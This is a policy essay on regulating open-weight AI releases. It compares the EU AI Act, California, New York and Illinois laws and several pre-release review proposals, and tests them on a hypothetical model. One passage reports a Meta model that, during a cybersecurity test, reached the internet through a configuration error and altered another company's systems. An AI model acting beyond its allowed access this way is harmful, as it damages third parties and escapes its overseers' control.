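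Two weeks would have been very little time, because the AI Office has to consult a board of national representatives before an evaluation and its request must give the company time to respond. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, four days before GLM-5.3's weights were due. Mätzler doesn't name the recipients, but providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties.

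A developer that releases the weights publicly straight after internal testing offers no such opportunity. The AI Office may know from the notification that the model is coming, but its undisputed power to demand access begins on the day of release.

### What a recall would do to open weights

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider fails to comply, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

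The two figures are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million. A startup with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 applies the same maximum to every offence.

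On September 11, 2026, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. It does not appear to have ordered one by early December.

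Recalling a closed model would work much like Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5, with the company switching off access for European users or for everyone. The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as stopping its further supply, and recall as getting it back from users or disabling it. If the same meanings apply to models, the developer of an open-weight model could comply with a withdrawal by deleting its official download page, but it could not comply with a recall.

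The Commission would then have to decide whether to fine a company for failing to do something impossible. It would have a stronger case for fining the company over an earlier failure, such as publishing the weights without a proper risk assessment. Honouring the Code would probably count in the company's favour, because the Commission must consider a provider's commitments when it sets a fine.

None of this requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. A developer that hears nothing from the Commission is free to release. If the Commission does have power before release, it could perhaps tell a company not to put a particular model on the market, but it would have to act in time and give reasons.

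The AI Office also prefers to start with informal discussions with providers, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice", and to use formal powers when those discussions are not enough. The discussions may well give the AI Office useful information before a release, but they depend on cooperation, much as CAISI's agreements do.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, delayed the rules for AI systems in high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. The 10^25 threshold and the loss of the open-source exemption remain in the consolidated text.

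From December 2, 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content showing people without their consent. This can affect open-source developers because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices. Someone who builds a "nudification" app from an open image model and gives it away cannot use the licence as a defence. It is less clear to what extent the ban applies to a developer that published only the underlying weights.

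Providers that put a model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have longer to comply, until August 2, 2027. DeepSeek therefore still has some months left for R1, which it released in January 2025, even though the weights have been available for almost two years.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Llama 3.1 405B would be well below the California threshold. All frontier model developers have some duties under the law, and they have many more if they and their affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

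SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights clearly fits this definition, and the words "modification" and "copying" describe a download better than they describe a chatbot. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can let CAISI or UK AISI test a model without triggering the duties that come with a release.

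New York's RAISE Act also covers making a model available for modification or copying. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article on the news site The Paypers, reports that the state has already opened registration for large developers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
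| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $500 million | $500 million |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish and follow one | Large developers must publish one |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is broadly similar. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An annual audit could easily come months after a company has published a model's weights. For open models, the audits may mainly be useful for checking, before the next release, whether the company keeps its promises.

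California also requires a report on each new frontier model. A large developer must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. It can publish the report with the model, so officials and the public may get no warning before the release.

The duty to follow a published framework may affect a release more. SB 53, for example, makes Amazon's promise to apply appropriate safeguards enforceable for frontier models. If Amazon published the weights of a frontier model that had crossed a threshold, without safeguards that would survive publication, California's attorney general could ask a court to fine the company.

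The weakness is that Amazon writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes and justifies the changes. A $1 million fine would also barely affect Amazon. Bad publicity and evidence disclosed in court might hurt it more.

SB 53 requires incident reports for catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack on one hospital with the open Heron would probably not qualify, though it might well have to be reported in Europe. SB 53 also requires reports of unauthorised access to weights that leads to death or injury, but this can hardly apply to weights the developer has released for anyone to download.

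New York came closer to restricting releases. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law much closer to California's. Even under the original version, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state could have gone to court afterwards. A state law that required permission to publish weights would raise the same First Amendment questions as a federal one.

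### Three developers compared

The computing thresholds make a large difference to the open models now coming out. Many large open models use only a small part of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any one token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token of training text. A model with 50 billion active parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens would therefore need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just above the EU threshold and about an eighth of the level in California and New York.

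A developer could therefore have to send the EU a full risk assessment while having no obligations to California or New York for the same model. The table compares a large American company (such as Amazon or Meta), Mistral, and a Chinese laboratory whose weights people download in both Europe and the United States.

| | Large American company | Mistral | Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for an open-source model below 10^25 operations | Copyright policy and training summary | The same | The same |
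| EU duties above 10^25 | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, security and an EU representative | The same, without the representative | The same as the American company |
| Code of Practice | Amazon and OpenAI have signed, Meta has not | Signed | No Chinese laboratory on the Commission's list |
| California and New York above 10^26 | Full duties | Full duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Full duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
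| Illinois audits from 2028 | Yes, as a large frontier developer | Only if it becomes one | Only if it counts as one |
| Government permission needed to publish weights | No | No | No |
| Ease of enforcement | Strong in both places, with political resistance in Europe | Strongest in the EU | Weak, unless it has business or assets there |

Exempting open models from the White House framework does not change any of these duties for the American company. Meta is also still bound by the Act, even though it chose not to sign the Code. Christoph expects companies that do not sign to receive more requests for information and to have to answer in more detail.

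Mistral has the least room to avoid the EU rules because it is based in Paris. If Large 4 exceeds 10^25 operations, Mistral had to give the AI Office a Model Report, or an interim one, by the time it released the weights in October. No American rule required Meta to give a government body a similar explanation when it released Muse Spark Open, unless that model exceeded 10^26 operations.

Mistral's obligations in the United States could change from one year to the next as its revenue grows. If its revenue is below $500 million, California would still require a basic report on any new frontier model and reports of critical incidents, but not a published safety framework.

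Under the state laws' revenue test, the Chinese laboratory's duties depend on who owns it. Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, and the test counts affiliates, so its Qwen team could qualify as a large developer if its model is large enough. An independent startup might not qualify. In the EU, revenue affects only the size of a fine and some simplified procedures for smaller companies, so the startup would have much the same duties as Alibaba.

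### Enforcing the rules abroad

A law that covers a Chinese laboratory may have little effect if the laboratory ignores it. The European Commission can request information, but a company with no European office or bank account could leave the request unanswered. If the company never appointed a representative, officials might have no one in Europe to write to. A California court judgment would also be hard to collect in Beijing.

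In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but its model weights remained publicly available.

The order had some effect because most people use DeepSeek through an app rather than running the weights themselves. Chinese laboratories also want paying customers, and one that sells hosted access to Europeans, or hopes to, could lose business in a dispute with the Commission.

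The Commission can also add a model to its public list of models with systemic risk, even if the developer has not notified the Commission. A European bank choosing between two models might avoid one whose developer had not answered the regulator's questions. This would reward developers that comply, though it would not stop criminals from using the model.

European companies that build products on Chinese weights are easier to regulate. The original developer normally remains the provider. But if the developer clearly excludes the EU market when it supplies a model to a company elsewhere, and that company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the company becomes the provider, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. A small software firm could then be responsible for assessing a model it did not train. The Commission could hold that firm accountable, but the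 firm would know less about the model than the original developer does.

American AI companies have offices and revenue in Europe, so the Commission can collect fines from them, but it may hesitate to impose them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law. Researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new AI Act powers anyway, arguing that the first few months would shape enforcement for years.

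The AI Office may also be understaffed. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission had asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the pace and resourcing of enforcement were drawing criticism by October. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that signed the appeal, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Under that approach, the office would focus on an open-weight developer only after the developer had nearly caught up with the leading closed laboratories.

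## Proposals for reviewing open weights before release

Neither the EU AI Act nor the American state laws give officials a dependable way to stop an open release before the developer uploads the weights. The proposals to change this differ in who would act, how early they would act, and, most importantly, whether the developer or the government decides what to do after a bad test result.

### Adding open models to the voluntary framework

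The White House could make the smallest proposed change without Congress. It reportedly plans to bring open models into its voluntary framework once they match Anthropic's Mythos-class models and GPT-5.6. Officials would ask for access shortly before release. If they found something dangerous, they could warn software makers and press the developer to wait, but the developer could still publish the weights.

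MacCarthy argues that a developer should have to reduce a model's risks whether or not it releases the weights. His example is Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model. During a cybersecurity test, an outside testing firm's configuration error let the model reach the internet, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on August 5, 2026, almost four weeks after it began offering the model to outside developers. Meta was already planning to publish the next version's weights, and MacCarthy sees no reason to excuse that version from tests that the closed one had to pass.

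In July 2026 Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Anthropic sells closed models and could gain from rules that burden open competitors, but the requirement would also apply to its own models. The company says it has never advocated a ban on open weights.

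While the framework stays voluntary, adding open models to it would mainly affect American companies, since Chinese laboratories have little reason to take part.

### Marginal risk as a threshold

A government could review a model, or refuse permission to publish it, only when the marginal risk of releasing it exceeds a limit. The marginal risk of releasing a model m is R(S + m) − R(S), where R(S) is the expected harm when attackers have a set of tools S. A fixed threshold, such as the abilities of Mythos Preview, instead assesses a model without considering which tools attackers already have.

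R Street Institute's *Model Panic* similarly considers whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who gets it easily and who has to look elsewhere.

Nobody can measure R directly, so officials would have to rely on test scores. A badly designed rule could then allow the danger to grow in small steps. In July, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, the test of browser attacks, and Kimi K3 scored 32%. Suppose a model can skip review if it scores no more than ten points above the best open model. K3 would qualify, and so would later models scoring 42%, 52% and 62%, since each would be only ten points above the one before. The last would beat Mythos Preview's 57.2%, and no government would have examined any of them. Officials could prevent this by keeping the comparison model fixed for a year or by adding an absolute limit.

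Under a marginal-risk rule, the order of release also matters. If two laboratories finish equally dangerous models in the same week, the first to upload adds a lot of risk and the second adds almost none. An American developer might therefore wait for a Chinese laboratory to publish first. Blocking the second model would protect very few people, even though the incentive to wait looks odd.

Marginal risk also shrinks with time. If an equally capable open model would appear in 150 days anyway, publishing now gives attackers access 150 days earlier. This supports delaying a release until defenders have made repairs, but it is a poor argument for a permanent ban.

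AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (August 2025), an essay opposing restrictions, found little evidence that open models were materially raising catastrophic risk above the baseline. One reason it cited was that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The essay predates Mythos Preview and Kimi K3. Comparing risk with a baseline is still the right approach, but the result is now less reassuring for cyber attacks.

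### Releasing the weights in stages

Özcan and colleagues favour tiered release, in which a developer widens access in stages as it demonstrates that the model is safe. After a bad result, the developer stays at the current stage.

Moonshot and Z.ai both offered hosted access before releasing the weights, though no American rule required it, so staged release can work even with developers that officials cannot compel. But each company chose its own timetable. CAISI's report on GLM-5.3 took 34 days, so CAISI could have finished it before the upload if Z.ai had offered 45 days of hosted access. CAISI would also have needed a private copy of the weights to test what happens when somebody retrains the model.

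Staging costs the developer fairly little because it can sell access during those 45 days, so it is easier to accept than a review that holds up the whole launch. But hosted use doesn't fully predict open use. An attacker who knows that the developer keeps logs may wait until the weights can be downloaded, so a hosted period without incidents is only modest evidence that a model is safe to publish.

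Only a law can force an unwilling company to stage its releases, and a country cannot enforce that law against a foreign company that does no business there.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes a safe harbour from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. The leading laboratories want Congress to let them work together against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The safe harbour would protect them from antitrust liability for this cooperation only if they publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those versions pass independent risk evaluations.

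The aim is to get more American open models, and the review would make the extra releases safer. Congress would have to create the safe harbour, and the duty would begin when a laboratory claimed the safe harbour. If a model failed its evaluation, the laboratory would not have to publish it.

This might give a laboratory that earns its money from closed models an incentive to fail the evaluation, because it could then keep its antitrust protection without releasing its weights. The evaluator would have to be independent enough to resist companies that exaggerate the danger of their own models, as well as those that play it down.

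The bargain offers little to Nvidia or a startup that already publishes its weights, unless the company wants to cooperate with rivals on security. Chinese laboratories would have no reason to join.

Congress could instead protect developers from victims' lawsuits if their models pass a specified test. AI Frontiers criticizes several states for trying to make developers liable for what other people do with their models without giving open developers a clear way to comply. The protection would give developers a strong reason to take the test, but if the test missed a flaw, a hospital harmed as a result might have nobody to sue.

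### Compulsory tests and the power to block a release

Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed licensing open models. AI Frontiers describes bipartisan proposals under which a frontier model could be released openly only with a low-risk licence, and uploading or even downloading an unlicensed one would be a crime.

In September 2026, Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill that could produce something close to an approval requirement. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the draft. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic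 risks.

The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September and were still arguing about who would run the tests. The bill would cover models with "the most advanced capabilities", and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have such models. The bill might therefore not cover an open model several months behind theirs, and the White House's "state-of-the-art" standard could also exclude it.

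The draft would also override state AI laws. If it cancelled the duties in California, New York and Illinois but applied only to the three leading closed developers, a company like Meta or Amazon could have fewer obligations than it has now.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a bill that would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). As introduced in 2025, the bill puts the programme in the Energy Department and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that deployed such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. This fine is for not taking part, so a developer that cooperated could still publish its model after a bad result.

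Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI has also asked for mandatory rules, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates". A gate could require only that a model be tested before release, or it could require that the model pass the test. For open weights, requiring a pass offers much more protection.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed requiring a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The requirement suits a model that runs on a company's servers, but anyone running an open model could delete the switch. A strict version of the rule might therefore prevent open release.

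All these bills face political obstacles. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Solender reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation with regulation, and that President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Democrats won both houses in November, but Trump can still veto a bill. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. A law that let officials block publication would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

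### Duties on hosting sites, cloud providers and buyers

A government can also regulate the companies that distribute or run open models. MacCarthy wants a ban on models that fail their safety assessments, enforced through sites such as Hugging Face and cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Critics reply that copies spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm everyone except criminals, and thinks a ban would make dangerous models as unattractive to ordinary companies as anything else on the dark web. A ban probably would deter those companies, but they are not the main worry. Anthropic opposes barring American businesses from using Chinese open models partly because those who would misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

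MacCarthy's plan would work better for large models than for small ones. Most criminal groups would have to rent computing power to run a model as large as Kimi K3, and a cloud provider might be able to refuse them. They would not need a provider for a model that runs on one chip, like gpt-oss. Providers may also struggle to tell which model a customer is running without inspecting the customer's work, which many businesses would resist.

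Hosting sites such as Hugging Face could refuse to publish a powerful model's weights until the developer supplied an independent test result. This would affect Chinese laboratories, because they use Hugging Face to reach foreign developers. They could still publish on ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba, but they would lose some of their American audience.

Hedlin proposes that the US government promise to pay developers for American open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety, with payment only on delivery. He thinks the sum would have to reach tens of billions of dollars. He also proposes that some federal agencies prefer secure American open models to closed ones. If a model didn't meet the standards, the developer would lose the payment but could still publish the weights. Some open-weight companies have trouble raising capital, so the offer could influence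 them far more than a $1 million fine. Developers that have plenty of money or are outside the United States could ignore the offer.

### One model under each proposal

A hypothetical model called Heron illustrates how much the details of these proposals matter. An American startup plans to publish Heron's weights on March 1. Heron is as good at cyber attacks as Mythos Preview but took only 4 × 10^25 operations to train. It also has the hidden flaw that lets users obtain attack code for hospital equipment. This time, government testers would find the flaw given three weeks with the model. If nobody finds it earlier, a university group would discover it on March 15.

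| Rule in force | Government test before the weights are out | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current exemption for open models | No | Public on March 1, two weeks before anyone finds the flaw |
| Voluntary framework with a threshold at Mythos's level | Yes, if the startup agrees | The startup decides, and probably delays |
| 45 days of hosted access | Yes, if officials get a private copy | Still private when the testers or the university find the flaw |
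| Antitrust safe harbour | Only if the startup claims it | Probably public on March 1 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No, because Heron is below 10^26 operations | Public on March 1 |
| Senate draft with a power to block | Only if Heron counts as one of the most advanced models | The government can block release, and the startup can sue |
| Test required by hosting sites | Yes, if the test lasts three weeks | Off the main sites until repaired, unless the startup posts the file elsewhere |

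For Heron, what triggers a review matters more than the penalty. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is one of the stricter proposals, but it would not cover Heron because its trigger is a count of computing operations. The voluntary framework has no legal force, but it would probably catch the flaw, since most startups would rather delay a release than publish a model that officials had just linked to attacks on hospitals.

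Under a marginal-risk rule, whether the government reviewed Heron would depend on what other developers had released. The government would review Heron if the best open model in February were far behind it. If a Chinese laboratory had already published an equally capable model, Heron would be released without review, and its particular flaw would remain hidden.

When testers find the flaw, the most lasting remedy may be to warn the equipment manufacturer so it can fix the flaw, because repaired equipment is safe from that attack whichever model the attacker uses.

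If the startup were in Shenzhen, the American bills and the framework would have little effect. Hosting sites could still refuse the weights, and officials could still test Heron if the company chose to offer hosted access before releasing them.

### The case against further review

Pre-release review can concentrate power. Open developers cannot follow rules about monitoring and control, so such rules may leave only closed companies at the frontier. AI Frontiers warns of a "digital feudalism" in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent their most important tools from a few companies.

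More than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, made a related argument in Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). CEPA, a think tank, reports that OpenAI signed days later. The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release, but argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and several other signatories also profit from open models, but Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 in June, which cut off thousands of customers, is good evidence for their point.

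The government gains power too, because officials who can refuse permission to publish can also delay a company they dislike or demand favours from it. The secrecy of the June export order and the August framework gives open developers good reason to worry about this.

Review would also hinder independent research that requires access to the weights. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, developers had shared more than 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models. A review limited to the most capable models would leave nearly all of this work unaffected. But safety researchers particularly need the most capable models, because new dangers appear in them first.

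If American open models arrive late or not at all, people will use Chinese ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open weights would give other countries the lead in open models. An article in Lawfare compares the spread of Chinese models to China's earlier telecoms projects abroad. Ethiopia came to depend on the network from one such project, and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain bargaining power over it.

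AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. The draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, so a Chinese company could sell foreigners the use of a model while keeping the weights in China. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, an American national security think tank, writes in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that the draft signals a potential shift in Beijing's longtime support for open weights. Downloaded models would keep working, but a foreign business that had built its products on them might never get the next version. American open models would be a useful alternative, but a slow American review would make them less competitive.

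Developers can also avoid American rules by publishing from another country. After the June order against Anthropic, the city government of Rio de Janeiro released an open model built on Qwen, and a Japanese laboratory advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls. Lawfare treats both as deliberate responses to American policy. Neither the city nor the laboratory had to move to avoid American rules. Avoiding them would be harder for an American developer, which has staff, investors and customers in the United States, but a startup could consider the rules when deciding where to locate.

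AI Frontiers also argues that much of the protection can come from outside the model. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can repair software, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can check what their customers order. These defences work against the misuse of any model, including those that no government reviewed.

### The case for testing before an irreversible release

The main argument for reviewing open weights is that mistakes in them last longer than mistakes in closed models. Suppose a closed model has a dangerous flaw that the developer fixes after 14 days. If the same model is open, and an equally capable open model with the same weakness would have appeared anyway after 150 days, the mistake gives attackers about 11 times as long. A test that catches the flaw before release is therefore worth correspondingly more for the open model.

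CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to Beijing. Officials do not yet have reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, so some of their judgements may be wrong. If they wrongly clear an open model, people around the world can adapt it for cyber attacks or biological design.

Poor measurement is also a reason not to give testers too much power, since a bad test can block a harmless model. Delaying a model by mistake is still better than releasing a dangerous one, because open weights can't be recalled once they are out. But this is true only if the delay is short, since models lose value quickly and a six-month wait could ruin a startup.

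The signatories of Nvidia's letter say that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. This is often true for software, because a defender can find a flaw and distribute a fix within days. Anthropic expects biology to be different, because a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. Anthropic would test each model before release to settle the question, and says the tests might also show that an open model's risks can be reduced.

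Even opponents of restrictions accept some review before release. An essay in AI Frontiers says that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get a third-party evaluation before release, share the findings with CAISI or UK AISI, and document why they decided to publish. This is close to what Anthropic wants. The essay does not support restricting models on weak evidence, and would allow open release unless a model poses an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure could reduce.

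China may also be moving towards earlier review. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), Beijing is converging on a tiered system in which companies could freely release models with basic capabilities, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. In July, CNAS cited a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access, including a ban on public release.

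A Chinese review would mainly protect China's interests, and it might not stop a model that endangers only foreigners. But if the United States and China both held back their most dangerous models, American developers would have less reason to fear losing the market to an untested Chinese model during a month of testing. Hedlin thinks the two countries could agree on common safety standards more easily if both had frontier open models, because each would be giving up something similar. If the United States had none, China could dismiss the proposal as an attempt to hold back its industry.

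The evidence supports a short compulsory test for the few open models near the frontier more strongly than a general licence. A 30-day test with a firm deadline would do little to concentrate the market or slow research, and it would give defenders some warning. The harder decision is whether officials should be able to extend the delay after a bad result. Without that power, they would have to rely on the developer's good sense, which is probably enough for most American companies. It would fail with a developer that was short of money, convinced that the testers were wrong and determined to publish before a rival. Letting officials extend the delay only with a judge's approval would cover that case while making the power harder to misuse.
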